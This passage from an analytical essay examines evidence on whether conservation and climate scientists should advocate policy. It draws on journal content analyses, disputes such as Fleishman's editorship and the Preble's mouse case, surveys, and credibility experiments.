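The readers trained together and agreed on words to look for, but some still regularly found much more advocacy than others, so another team would have reported different percentages. The ranking of the journals is more reliable. Five of the eight readers found significantly more value-laden language in *Conservation Biology* than in every other journal, and seven found more stated preferences there than in three of the others. But Scott and colleagues do not report hiding the journals' names from the readers, who may have expected to find advocacy in a journal with "conservation" in its title.

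The test for value-laden language was also strict. Readers could accept "negative" as a description of a falling trend but count it as value-laden when it described a treatment's effect on habitat. A single value-laden phrase put a paper in the 94%. Scott and colleagues said they deliberately chose demanding standards because officials who suspect bias may ignore the research. That motive is reasonable, but the standards make the 94% a poor measure of how many authors were promoting anything. "Suffered from lower nesting success", for example, means that fewer nests succeeded, and hardly anybody would change their mind about a logging ban because it says "suffered".

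The 55% figure is more informative because a stated preference is easier to recognise than a loaded word, though it includes advice as mild as shading a pool. Some papers also had a section headed "Management Implications", which encourages authors to say what managers should do.

Lackey was one of the ten authors, and the paper uses his definition of policy advocacy. He had already written that advocacy pervaded the literature, so he helped design a test of his own claim. The count may still be right, but it would be more convincing if someone who disagreed with him had repeated it.

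The wording of a paper does not show whether its findings are biased. Scott and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined how researchers framed their questions or which locations and methods they chose. A biologist who writes that nests "suffered" may have more accurate results than one who writes neutrally but leaves out sites that contradict the conclusion.

### What conservation biologists thought of it

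Scott and colleagues also put questionnaires in 1,000 registration packs at the Society for Conservation Biology's 2006 meeting in San Jose, California, and got 305 back. Among the 141 respondents who regularly read *Conservation Biology*, 42% thought the journal regularly published research articles that advocated policy preferences, and another 33% thought it did so irregularly.

The researchers took this as agreement with their own count, but the agreement is loose. Only 34 regular readers of the *Journal of Wildlife Management* answered, and 35% of them said "regularly", which is close to the figure for *Conservation Biology*. For *Ecological Applications*, 19% of 59 readers said "regularly".

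When asked whether scientific journals should publish research papers that advocate policy preferences, 72% of respondents said yes, and 70% said yes about *Conservation Biology*. Many added conditions in the margins. Some wanted a preference to appear only when the science supported it, and others "only if the policy preference is clearly separated from the science". Some who said no wrote that authors could explain the consequences of different practices without recommending one.

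People who return a questionnaire about advocacy probably care more about the subject than non-respondents, so the 70% may not hold for the whole society. The result is still awkward for Scott and colleagues, who advised scientists to report their work in value-neutral language. They doubted that labelling a passage as advocacy would stop others from calling its authors advocates, but their respondents mostly seemed willing to take that risk.

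### What the literature advises about credibility

In *Credibility and advocacy in conservation science*, Cristi Horton and three co-authors studied the advice conservation scientists give each other about advocacy. They collected 136 articles and book chapters on the subject from 1976 to 2012. Two people sorted the sentences of each abstract by topic, and their results agreed closely. If a text had no abstract, they used its introduction or conclusion.

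On average, 51% of the text dealt with the danger of losing scientific credibility. Only 11% dealt with risks to biodiversity, and another 11% with risks to ecosystems and their functions. Authors also devoted more of their text to recommending that scientists advise or report (34%) than to recommending that they advocate (21%).

Horton's group searched for terms such as "credibility", "neutrality" and "science integrity", and kept only publications about the tension between science and advocacy. Authors who write about that tension naturally discuss credibility, and most of them presumably assumed that their readers already worried about extinction. The results therefore don't show that conservation scientists care more about their reputations than about wildlife.

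The advice itself is more interesting. Following Aristotle, Horton and her co-authors divided credibility into expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill, which means caring about other people's well-being. The literature had a lot to say about expertise (40% of the text) and trustworthiness (34%) but little about goodwill (8%). They thought this was a mistake, because different audiences want different things from a scientist. Their example is the golden-cheeked warbler, an endangered songbird:

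- Officials who are considering a change in the bird's legal status mainly need to know that the biologist is an expert.
- Birdwatchers who fear for its habitat on public land will assume that she means well, so she should show that she is honest and knows her subject.
- Ranchers who have just learned that their pasture is "critical habitat" want to know whether she cares what happens to them, and may react badly if she advocates anything.

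This improves on treating credibility as a single thing that a scientist either has or loses, and it fits the point that wolf biologists may go on trusting a colleague after ranchers have stopped. But the study analysed what authors wrote and did not test whether ranchers respond to goodwill as predicted. Advising a biologist to play down her expertise because her audience is nervous is also uncomfortable. If she doesn't care about the ranchers, a display of goodwill is a persuasion technique and would fail Nelson and Vucetich's test of transparency.

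The climate scientist James Hansen and the economist Mark Jaccard, both from outside conservation, chose to be arrested in climate protests. Horton and her co-authors made the stronger claim that these arrests did not harm scientific credibility and strengthened public recognition that scientists are citizens too. They offered no measurements of public opinion before or after the arrests.

They also found, unexpectedly, that authors who thought environmental policy should rest on natural science alone tended to want scientists to advocate. That makes some sense, because someone who believes that biology settles the policy has no reason to leave the choice to anyone else. Pielke's linear model predicts the same pattern. However, only about 1% of the text expressed this view of policy, so the pattern may come from a handful of publications.

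### What individual disputes can show

Counting words or topics reveals little about what happens when somebody objects to advocacy, or to the lack of it, so people in this debate turn to individual cases. A case can show how pressure works, for example through a hostile reply in a journal, an editor's contract or a reviewer's report. It cannot show how common such pressure is. Cases can make pressure seem more common than it is, because newspapers report disputes that end in resignations but not the thousands of uneventful reviews. They can also make it seem less common, because an author who quietly softens a finding leaves no record.

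Jonathan Gilligan, who teaches environmental science at Vanderbilt University, made this objection to a collection of such stories in *Are Cops on the Science Beat?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017). He wrote that readers cannot tell from alarming anecdotes whether they are the exception or the rule, and that the difference matters because scientific discussion might mostly work or might be broken throughout. The three disputes that follow have the same limitation.

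### The jumping mouse

The dispute over the Preble's meadow jumping mouse shows how easily each side can accuse the other of advocacy. Ramey and colleagues compared the mouse's skull and DNA with those of nearby subspecies to see whether it was distinct, and their 2005 paper cast doubt on its legal protection.

Several biologists replied in the same journal the next year. One group called the mouse "evolutionarily distinct" and wrote in their title that a mistaken view of its taxonomy undermined its conservation. A. Martin wrote the reply already mentioned, "Advocacy dressed up as science". K. A. Crandall's "Advocacy dressed up as scientific critique" began on the next page, according to the reference list in Scott and colleagues.

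Both sides could have been acting in good faith. How much two groups of mice must differ to count as separate subspecies is partly a convention, so honest biologists can disagree about the same skulls. They may also disagree about how much evidence is enough, as with the declining bird. Someone who fears losing a distinct subspecies forever will want stronger evidence before agreeing that this mouse isn't one.

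The charge of advocacy doesn't help anyone decide between them, because a researcher could be right about the DNA whether they sympathized with developers or with the mouse. Other researchers could re-examine the skulls and the genetic samples, but they had no comparable way to examine the authors' motives. Checking for value-laden wording wouldn't settle the question either. A title that says something "undermines conservation" would probably have counted as value-laden in Scott and colleagues' survey, whether or not the paper was right about the mouse.

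### The editor who took advocacy out

Erica Fleishman, an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, became editor of *Conservation Biology* around the start of 2010. She thought scientists should be advisers. The Chronicle Review's *Editor's Ouster Revealed a Split in the Discipline* (2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. She found that a small minority of papers spelled out the policies their authors wanted, and she regularly asked for changes to those lines, sometimes after the journal had accepted the paper. She said she never threatened to block a paper over these requests.

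In 2012 the governing board of the Society for Conservation Biology, which owns the journal, decided not to renew her contract. The board told her this was because she tended to remove advocacy statements from research papers, according to Akst's *To Advocate or Not?*, a news item in The Scientist that June. Akst was relaying a report by ScienceInsider, the news service of the journal *Science*.

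The Chronicle Review's later account puts more weight on a fight over the society's bylaws. Several board members proposed a rule that would have made Fleishman publish the society's policy statements without peer review. She thought everything in the journal should be peer reviewed, and wrote to her editorial board about the proposal. Many people complained to the governing board, and the rule failed. Fleishman said the dispute was partly about power between her and the board. The two explanations are compatible, since an editor who edits out advocacy is likely to resist printing it unreviewed. But nobody can be sure she would have lost the job over the edits alone.

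Her opponents never put their case to the Chronicle Review, and its interviewees would not name them, but a case for them is easy to construct. The society openly took political positions. The Society for Conservation Biology's *2012 Annual Report* (2012) records that in the same year the society helped to urge Mexico's president to supply fishing gear that would not kill the vaquita, a very rare porpoise, and urged Brazil's president to keep as much legal protection for the rainforest as possible. A society that lobbies presidents could reasonably expect to print its positions in its own journal. Authors might also resent an editor who asks them to drop a recommendation that the reviewers had let stand.

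Fleishman's side had a good answer to the first point. Readers trust a journal because reviewers have checked its contents, and unreviewed statements published there benefit from that trust. She believed a small group wanted to use the journal for a purpose unsuited to a scientific journal.

Between a third and half of the editorial board resigned, by several estimates. They included David Ehrenfeld, who had founded the journal. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott told the Chronicle Review that the rank and file wanted to "preserve the purity of the science", which he found simplistic because he thought all science was value-laden. His impression of the rank and file is hard to reconcile with the 70% at San Jose who would let the journal publish papers that advocate. Perhaps opinion had shifted in six years, or perhaps people objected more to how the board treated Fleishman than to advocacy.

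The person who lost her position in this case had been trying to reduce advocacy, whereas critics of advocacy usually warn that it will harm the advocates. The board then lost a large share of its journal's editors. So pressure can come from either side of the dispute, at least in a field whose members share a cause.

Paul Beier, then the society's president, expected the journal to print occasional policy statements without review but with clear labels. That covers the society's own statements but not the recommendations Fleishman had been editing in research papers. Conservation Biology's *Style Guide for Authors* from September 2014 has pages of instructions about commas, bird names and misplaced modifiers, but no rule about recommending policy. It forbids a separate conclusions section, where Scott and colleagues had found the most advocacy, but the only reason it gives is that conclusions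 belong in the discussion. By 2019, the journal's guide called for a statement from every author, of up to 140 characters, on the paper's "practical or policy importance". Authors can no longer leave policy entirely to the reader, although they can write the statement without recommending anything.

### The finding that a reviewer feared

In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend and his collaborators submitted a paper to *Nature* that combined many earlier studies of plant diversity. Species are going extinct unusually fast worldwide, and ecologists had generally assumed that the number of species in each place was falling too. Vellend's group found no such fall on average. Some native species had disappeared from the places studied, but newcomers had replaced them, and in many places the total had risen.

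The journalist Keith Kloor reported what happened next, quoting from the review, in *The Science Police* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2017). The first reviewer was uneasy about the paper's "large policy implications". He granted that the authors had been careful to say they were discussing only local changes, but he expected journalists to ignore this and report that biodiversity was not declining. He wrote, "I think it is important not to pave the way for that conclusion". *Nature* rejected the paper. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it soon afterwards, and no public confusion followed.

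The reviewer's worry had some basis. "Plant diversity is not falling" would be a bad summary of the study, and a politician could use it to argue against protecting anything. The result also depends on what the researchers count. Like the lake in Lackey's example, a meadow can keep the same number of species while losing the ones that live nowhere else. And because the study covered only the habitat that remained, it could not measure what had been lost to farms and car parks. A reviewer could reasonably have asked the authors to stress these points.

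He could also have asked for stronger evidence than usual because a mistake would be harmful. That is a legitimate use of values on Heather Douglas's view of inductive risk. But in the passages Kloor quotes, the reviewer feared that newspapers would misreport the finding even if it was correct, and more evidence would not have prevented that. A reviewer who holds back accurate results because of how others may interpret them is using values in place of evidence.

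It is unclear from Kloor's account how much the review contributed to the rejection. *Nature* rejects most of what it receives, and the editors may have had other reasons. The calm reception of the published paper also doesn't prove that the reviewer was wrong about the press, because journalists might have paid more attention if it had appeared in *Nature*.

Vellend credited the reviewer with writing down what he was thinking, but worried about how many other reviewers might mark a paper down for the same reason without admitting it. He had some grounds for this. Colleagues at a conference raised the same objections as the reviewer, and another scientist sent him a series of hostile emails and offered to be his "personal scientific watchdog". Peter Kareiva and Michelle Marvier, two ecologists who had edited major journals, wrote that they had seen reviewers worry as much about political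 fallout as about whether the science was sound. They had seen far more reviews than Vellend had, but they were not neutral, because they had their own quarrel with the founders of conservation biology over whether the field should do more for people.

Three researchers wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that Kloor's article, which was partly about climate science, had reversed the meaning of their work. Kloor replied in *Science Police* that they had mischaracterised his article. Their dispute was about climate research and doesn't affect the words he quoted from Vellend's reviewer.

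### Agenda-driven science

Peery and colleagues reserved the charge of "agenda-driven science" for scientists who break a professional norm in order to promote a desired outcome. They did not object to advocacy itself, since they found it hard to imagine what state the environment would be in if scientists had never urged anyone to act.

By these criteria, nearly everything Scott and colleagues counted is innocent. An author who writes "degraded" out of habit is not acting intentionally, and one who recommends shading a pool breaks no norm. The scientists on either side of the mouse dispute would also be innocent if they honestly reported what they thought the evidence showed, even if they badly wanted the mouse to keep or lose its protection.

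Vellend's reviewer is harder to judge. While helping to decide what a journal would publish, he deliberately tried to protect the public's belief in a biodiversity crisis. Whether he broke a norm depends on whether a norm is what scientists think reviewers should do or what reviewers actually do. Most scientists would say that reviewers should judge the evidence. But if Kareiva and Marvier are right about how reviewers behave, his conduct may have been quite normal, and a profession whose members share a goal may be slow to notice when its habits favour that goal.

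Requiring intention protects people who make honest mistakes, and any fair definition of misconduct needs something like it. But intention is hard to prove. Peery and colleagues worried that, as disputes become more polarised, scientists will be tempted to bend the rules to win. People in such disputes are also quick to assume that their opponents are doing this, so "agenda-driven" could become another accusation they make in the titles of their papers.

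One way to reduce that danger is to identify the broken norm before considering the motive. Suppose a biologist drops three survey sites from her study because they had too many birds. Other scientists can compare the paper with her field notes, see that the sites are missing, and correct the estimate by including them, even if they never find out why she dropped them.

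## What scientists and the public say they want

In late 1999 and early 2000, a team at Oregon State University surveyed people in the Pacific Northwest about what scientists should do when agencies decide how to manage forests, rivers and wildlife. *Advocacy and Credibility of Ecological Scientists in Resource Decisionmaking* (Lach, List and colleagues, 2003) and *The role of scientists in the environmental policy process* (Steel, List and colleagues, 2004) describe the survey. It covered ecologists, managers at agencies such as the U.S. Forest Service, members of environmental and industry groups, and what the team called the attentive public, meaning people who had already taken part in such decisions, for example by speaking at a hearing or commenting on a plan. Response rates ranged from 60% for the interest groups to 82% for the ecologists.

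Respondents could agree with as many roles as they liked. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed with each one.

| Scientists should... | Ecologists (155) | Managers (167) | Interest groups (119) | Attentive public (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only report results and leave decisions to others | 39% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| report results and interpret them for others | 87% | 78% | 76% | 68% |
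| work closely with managers to integrate results into decisions | 77% | 90% | 84% | 83% |
| actively advocate for specific policies they prefer | 16% | 8% | 46% | 36% |
| make the decisions | 4% | 7% | 26% | 21% |

### Helping managers and recommending policies

The two most popular roles, interpreting results and helping to integrate them into decisions, are different from policy advocacy. Suppose a forest agency has decided to log a valley without harming its salmon. A biologist could help integrate research into that decision by working out with the managers how wide a strip of trees would keep the stream cool enough for the fish. Telling the agency not to log the valley would be advocacy. Among managers, 90% wanted scientists to help with integration and 8% wanted them to advocate policies, so roughly 82% or more supported integration without supporting advocacy.

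Nelson and Vucetich, citing Lach and colleagues, noted that people have used "advocacy" to mean interpreting facts for managers, working closely with them and even making policy decisions. Whether the managers in the survey favoured advocacy therefore depends on the definition, since nearly all of them favoured scientists working closely with managers but hardly any favoured scientists supporting a particular policy.

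Steel and colleagues suggested that managers might see policy advocacy as part of their own job, and accept scientists as authorities on the science but not as advocates.

In *Science and Scientists in the U.S. Environmental Policy Process*, Steel, Lach and Warner (2009) report repeating the survey across the United States in 2007, this time with a sample of the general public. They received replies from 355 scientists, 272 managers, 287 leaders of interest groups and 1,605 members of the public. Managers, interest groups and the public again favoured integration, and this time scientists did too. The public leaned slightly towards scientists advocating preferred policies, with an average score of 3.37 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.23 among interest groups, 2.95 (close to neutral) among scientists and 2.75 among managers.

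The ecologists in the first survey had averaged only 2.20, but that survey covered one region, where lawsuits and protests over logging and the northern spotted owl had been unusually bitter. Ecologists elsewhere may have been more relaxed about advocacy all along, so the difference may not mean that scientists warmed to advocacy between the surveys.

Both surveys also measured belief in what the researchers called positivism, roughly the view that science provides objective truths about the world. In the first survey, members of the attentive public who held this view more strongly tended to be more supportive of scientists advocating policies (a correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among the ecologists, the correlation was close to zero. The national survey found a similar link across all four groups combined.

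If people welcome scientists' recommendations partly because they think science alone produced them, they could be less receptive to a biologist who openly states the values behind hers. The surveys can't show whether this would happen, because respondents answered questions about advocacy in general and did not judge actual recommendations.

### What climate scientists fear

The interviews in *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* go further into scientists' reasons than the percentages, which don't explain why so few ecologists wanted to advocate. The interviews are with people in climate science, a field more politically divisive than most of conservation biology. Lydia Messling and two co-authors analysed conversations with 27 people in the United States and 20 in Britain, which lasted 70 minutes on average. Six of the 47 worked mainly on communicating climate science. The researchers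 chose people for their expertise and found others through them, so the study shows what worried them but not how common each worry is among scientists.

One worry was that advocacy biases science, or makes people suspect that it does. An interviewee thought that activists could still do valid research but had "lost something in terms of the objectivity". Another worry was that scientists abuse their authority when they speak outside their field to people who can't tell where their expertise ends. Scientists' saying that they were speaking only as citizens did not seem to help. One interviewee pointed out that reporters call them because they are scientists, not random citizens. This supports Nelson and Vucetich's doubt that a scientist can ever set her title aside.

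The interviewees were particularly afraid of other scientists. One recalled a senior researcher publicly accusing a group of unnamed colleagues of seeking fame and not knowing what they were talking about. Many of the younger interviewees wanted to do more advocacy but feared for their careers, and some were willing to wait until they had established their reputations. As Nelson and Vucetich would expect, scientists can resent a colleague and still trust her data, but a young researcher can lose a job because of that resentment alone.

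Staying silent also carried risks. One scientist who had said nothing about certain topics was accused of being "an advocate on the other side". Others felt a duty to correct politicians who misused their findings, or to warn people of harm, and one compared keeping quiet to a doctor not telling a patient about a cancer.

Interviewees also described how scientists who try not to advocate can end up doing so. A scientist presents her findings to officials without recommending anything. When the officials don't change the policy, she assumes they misunderstood and explains the findings again. But they may have understood the first time and decided to accept the risk. By treating their decision as a misunderstanding, she assumes, as in Pielke's linear model, that anyone who knew the facts would want what she wants.

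### How far scientists say they would go

The interviews took place between April and August 2018, before Gardner and Wordley called on scientists to join civil disobedience. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) summarises a later global survey about climate change, in which more scientists agreed than disagreed that scientists should do more advocacy and protest. Almost half said they were willing to engage in civil disobedience. About a quarter said they had taken part in protests, and those who worked on climate change were especially likely to have done so.

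"More agreed than disagreed" may describe less than a majority, because some people take neither side. Some scientists who say yes to civil disobedience on a questionnaire may also be unwilling to risk arrest. Scientists who care about the climate are probably more likely to complete a survey about it, which would make the profession look more militant than it is.

The problem of who replies is especially clear in another international survey. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Finnerty, Piazza and Levine in which climate scientists generally saw science and activism as compatible. But roughly half of the sample belonged to an activist group such as Greenpeace or Extinction Rebellion, and these members were the most likely to see no conflict. The survey is therefore not good evidence of what climate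 scientists typically think, let alone conservation biologists.

### What the public says

Thürmer and colleagues also collect results from studies of the public:

- In a U.S. survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2024, 51% agreed that scientists should take an active role in public policy debates. Among Democrats the figure was 67%, and among Republicans 35%.
- In a 2025 study of 68 countries by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, 54% supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it.
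- In 15 Danish focus groups, which P. B. Nicolaisen reported in 2022, there was strong support for neutral communication about climate science over communication that tells people which policy to adopt.

The Danish groups included journalists and scientists as well as ordinary citizens, and group discussions can show how people reason but not how many hold a view. The global figure is also less informative than it looks, because Thürmer and colleagues call it support for "advocacy" without quoting the question. Respondents may have been thinking of scientists helping officials use research or urging them to adopt a policy, and the Oregon surveys found that support differs greatly between the two.

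American opinion may be a poor guide to other countries. According to Thürmer and colleagues, the 68-country study found that Americans who trusted science were much more likely to want scientists involved in public life. This link was weaker elsewhere, and in some countries people who trusted science were less likely to want scientists involved.

Researchers disagree about whether scientists or the public are keener on advocacy. Both Oregon surveys found that the public was keener, and Messling and her co-authors say that people, particularly in the United States, may expect more advocacy than scientists are comfortable with. Thürmer and colleagues, citing surveys from Germany and the United States, say that scientists are keener. They could both be right, because the surveys covered different kinds of scientists. The Oregon team questioned ecologists, many of whom had spent their careers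 on basic research, while the German and American study compared citizens with climate scientists, who have had more reason to take up politics.

### Why the wording matters

Garrard and colleagues cite a 2015 Pew survey in which 87% of scientists thought that scientists should take an active role in policy debates. In the first Oregon survey, only 16% of ecologists thought that scientists should advocate for policies they prefer. The surveys covered different scientists, 15 years apart, but the questions differ at least as much. A science arbiter who testifies about extinction risks takes an active role in a debate without advocating a policy, and so does an honest broker. The phrase "they prefer" may also have lowered support, because it makes a recommendation sound like a matter of taste. More ecologists might have approved of advocating "policies that the evidence supports", although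 that wording hides the value judgment that "they prefer" makes explicit.

Most of the conservation biologists who answered the San Jose questionnaire would let journals publish papers that advocate policies, but some of them may not have wanted to write such papers themselves.

The alternatives a survey offers also affect its results. In the Oregon table, 39% of ecologists agreed that scientists should only report results, and 87% agreed that they should also interpret them. These figures add up to 126%, so at least a quarter of the ecologists agreed with both. They may have seen no contradiction, because the first statement also said that others should make the decisions, and scientists can explain results to the people who decide. A survey that forced these ecologists to choose would have recorded some as supporting a minimal role and others as supporting a larger one.

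Pew seems to have posed a choice of that kind in 2019. Thürmer and colleagues report that four in ten Americans answered that scientists should concentrate on establishing sound facts rather than contribute to policy debates. They take this as confirmation that people prefer neutral communication, but six in ten did not choose that answer.

The Danish focus groups need not contradict the polls either. Someone can want scientists to take part in climate policy debates and still want them to explain what each policy would do without saying which is best.

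### Approving of advocacy and hearing an opponent

People who are asked whether "scientists" should advocate have to imagine the scientist and the policy for themselves, and many probably imagine someone who agrees with them. In both Oregon surveys, people with strongly pro-environmental values were more likely to support advocacy, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and political outlook. These respondents had good reason to expect that ecologists would recommend policies they liked. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in the Pew survey may have a similar explanation, if both groups expect scientists to side with Democrats.

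Suppose a wolf enthusiast tells a pollster that scientists should speak up about policy. A biologist then says that wolves have recovered enough to be hunted. The enthusiast may well decide that this biologist has overstepped or is biased toward ranchers. She answered the pollster sincerely, but she was imagining a scientist who shared her views.

Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, cite research showing that people think better of scientists whose recommended policies match their own views. They connect this with biased assimilation, the tendency to accept welcome information readily and look for faults in the rest. This suggests that a scientist can't rely on general goodwill towards advocacy, because the people she most needs to persuade are those who disagree with her.

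Their own study asked 927 Americans how competent, honest and caring they thought scientists were, in connection with extreme heat and an animal-borne disease linked to food poisoning. They used a statistical method to sort people by their patterns of answers into five groups, from "Enthusiasts", who had great confidence in scientists, to the "Estranged", who had little and were the most cut off from scientific institutions. The study measured whether people believe scientists rather than what they want scientists to do, so it doesn't show how many in each group would welcome advocacy. But it suggests that an average such as 51% hides large differences in what people would think of a scientist before she recommended anything.

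All five groups rated scientists' competence above their integrity and their goodwill. This fits Horton's advice about worried ranchers, since even people suspicious of scientists seem to doubt their motives more than their knowledge. Bhatti and Wald also cite a 2016 Pew report in which only 23% of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Their conclusion that most Americans were sceptical of climate scientists' motives is a little strong, because someone who thinks such concern plays a part only some of the time may not be especially suspicious. But a rancher who already wonders whose interests a biologist is serving is unlikely to be reassured when she recommends the policy that will cause him to lose sheep.

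## Experiments on whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Surveys record what people think of advocacy in general, while experiments can show how they react to a particular scientist who advocates something. Researchers usually invent a scientist, write several versions of a short text about him, and give each reader one version at random. If readers of one version trust him less, the difference in wording is the likely reason. Most of the experiments described here concern climate scientists, and nearly all the participants were Americans. The experiments measure credibility with the public, not with other scientists or officials.

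Researchers often report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

### Showing feelings and recommending policies

A scientist can go beyond plain reporting without recommending anything, for example by expressing hope or fear. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 882 Americans read a blog post about climate change by a fictional Professor Wilson, who sounded hopeful, frightened or neutral. On a seven-point scale, readers rated his credibility at 5.02 when he was hopeful, 5.01 when he was frightened and 4.86 when he was neutral. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

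Some readers got a personal story about a heatwave in Wilson's town, and others got statistics about heatwaves. Readers of the story rated him more credible when he was hopeful (5.18) than when he was neutral (4.70). Van Eck and van der Meer also concluded that scientists who stick to facts are more credible if they stay neutral, but Wilson's tone made no significant difference to his credibility among readers who got the statistics.

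*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* by John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) reports the best-known experiment on policy advocacy. More than 1,200 American adults read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. Thürmer and colleagues later described the materials as an interview with the Associated Press, but van Eck and van der Meer, who adapted the format, described them as Facebook posts in which the scientist wrote about the interview. Participants would therefore have seen a few sentences from him rather than a whole interview.

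Only one of the six statements, a recommendation to use more nuclear power, lowered his credibility, possibly because nuclear power is unpopular with some of the people who would normally trust a climate scientist. None of the statements affected trust in climate scientists as a group. These results count against the claim that recommending a policy always lowers a scientist's credibility.

It does not show that people regard advocates and neutral experts the same way. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people thought a climate scientist wanted to persuade them even when he only reported recent findings, though they thought so more strongly when he recommended something. If readers already suspect a climate scientist of having an agenda, they may learn little from an open recommendation.

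Beall and colleagues, four of whom were also on Kotcher's team, tested whether people's reaction to advocacy depends on the policy the scientist recommends. In late 2015 they showed 2,453 American adults part of a newspaper article by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another added a recommendation that most people would accept, and a third added one likely to divide them. For flu, the widely acceptable recommendation was to put up signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the divisive one was a law requiring every American to get a flu shot each year.

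The table shows how each recommendation changed the scientist's credibility, on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with describing the danger alone.

| Topic | Widely acceptable recommendation | Divisive recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

\* Statistically significant

Only the recommendation for compulsory flu shots significantly reduced the scientist's credibility, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The divisive recommendation on severe weather, to restrict building on the coast, increased it. Beall and colleagues suggested that the results differed because a vaccine mandate would affect everyone, while most people own no land by the sea. This explanation is a guess, since they acknowledged that the policies also differed in other ways.

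The gains may come from information given alongside the recommendation rather than from the recommendation itself. The flu versions with a recommendation also described the measure as simple, inexpensive and effective, which the version about the danger did not. Readers may have given the scientist credit for telling them that something could be done. A science arbiter could also have told them this without urging anyone to pass a law.

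Participants also rated the scientist's motives. Those who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible on all four topics, and those who thought he wanted to promote himself found him less credible. On flu and climate change, people who thought he wanted to persuade them trusted him slightly more, after accounting for the other motives they saw in him. This counts against the view that scientists must hide the wish to persuade. But the researchers could not assign beliefs about his motives at random, so people may have judged his motives by how much they already trusted him.

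How scientists make recommendations may also matter. Post and Bienzeisler (2024) compared the honest broker with the "epistocrat", a scientist who thinks expert knowledge is a reason to let experts' conclusions decide policy. Thürmer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that acting as an honest broker can greatly help scientists avoid the drawbacks of advocacy. Dablander and colleagues cite Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), who found that some messages from scientists promoting climate policy backfired with Republicans and Independents. Scientists therefore have some room to recommend policies, but the statements in Kotcher's experiment do not show how much.

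### Taking sides in party politics

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment, run the following summer, on how learning of the endorsement affected people's trust. Half of 4,260 American adults read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Trump.

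Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced the belief that *Nature* gives well-informed advice by 0.85 standard deviations and the belief that it is impartial by 0.63, both large effects. Among Biden supporters, these beliefs rose by 0.11 and 0.05, and only the first increase was statistically significant.

The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, participants could ask for articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. About 37% of Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement asked for an article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement also became less trusting of American scientists in general, though only by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The endorsement had no detectable effect on participants' views of Biden or Trump.

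Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse a candidate lost two to three times as much trust as those who were certain it had. Zhang took this as evidence that people were learning something new about the journal, rather than being put in a bad mood by a reminder of politics. It also suggests that scientists lose less trust through advocacy when people already expect it, though people who expect it may have trusted them less to begin with.

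Most scientists who discuss politics do so in their own names, not through a journal. In the working paper *Politicized Scientists* by Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), 1,704 Americans rated fictional scientists with Twitter profiles, and a repetition with 2,000 others gave nearly the same results. Each person rated five scientists, whose biographies and posts made them look strongly or moderately Democratic, strongly or moderately Republican, or neutral. The researchers also varied the scientists' sex, field, seniority and university at random.

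This is how far the scientists' credibility differed from that of the neutral scientist in the main experiment:

| Scientist | All participants | Democratic participants | Republican participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

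Most of the penalty came from people on the other political side, so the overall figures depend on who is in the audience. But the strongly Republican scientist also lost some credibility with Republicans. The size of this scientist's loss may partly reflect the post the researchers chose, since a different strongly Republican post might have offended fewer people.

Alabrese and colleagues gave a simpler version of the experiment to 135 journalists from several countries, using biographies but no posts. The journalists rated the strong Republican 33% less credible than the neutral scientist and were 40% less willing to feature that scientist's article in a newsletter. They rated the strong Democrat only 5% less credible, a difference that could be due to chance. About 62% of the journalists were liberal, and conservative journalists penalised the Democrat instead. A scientist may therefore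 have trouble reaching the public if journalists dislike her politics, whatever readers would have thought of her.

In another part of the study, fictional economists shared research on politically charged subjects, with or without signs of their own politics. Republicans trusted an economist less for sharing research that conflicted with their views, and less still if the economist also seemed left-wing. This matters for Lackey's case because a scientist can lose trust merely by reporting an unwelcome finding. A biologist who says that a dam will probably wipe out the salmon may annoy the dam's supporters even if she recommends nothing. To measure how much trust is lost through advocacy, researchers would have to compare a biologist who reports this finding and advocates a policy with one who only reports the finding.

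In *Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026), Byron Hyde concludes from *Nature*'s endorsements and from experiments that political involvement substantially reduces trust, and that scientists should generally avoid it. That is reasonable advice about endorsing candidates, but the experiments by Kotcher and Beall give it much less support when scientists recommend a policy, such as a tax rebate for solar panels, without telling anyone how to vote.

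Zhang thought the results strongly supported Donner's view that scientists risk more as they move from science towards advocacy. The large penalty for an endorsement fits that view, but an endorsement also puts the scientist on one side of an existing conflict between parties, so it differs from a policy statement in kind as well as degree. Donner's continuum also does not predict that a scientist would gain trust by recommending limits on coastal building.

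### Joining protests

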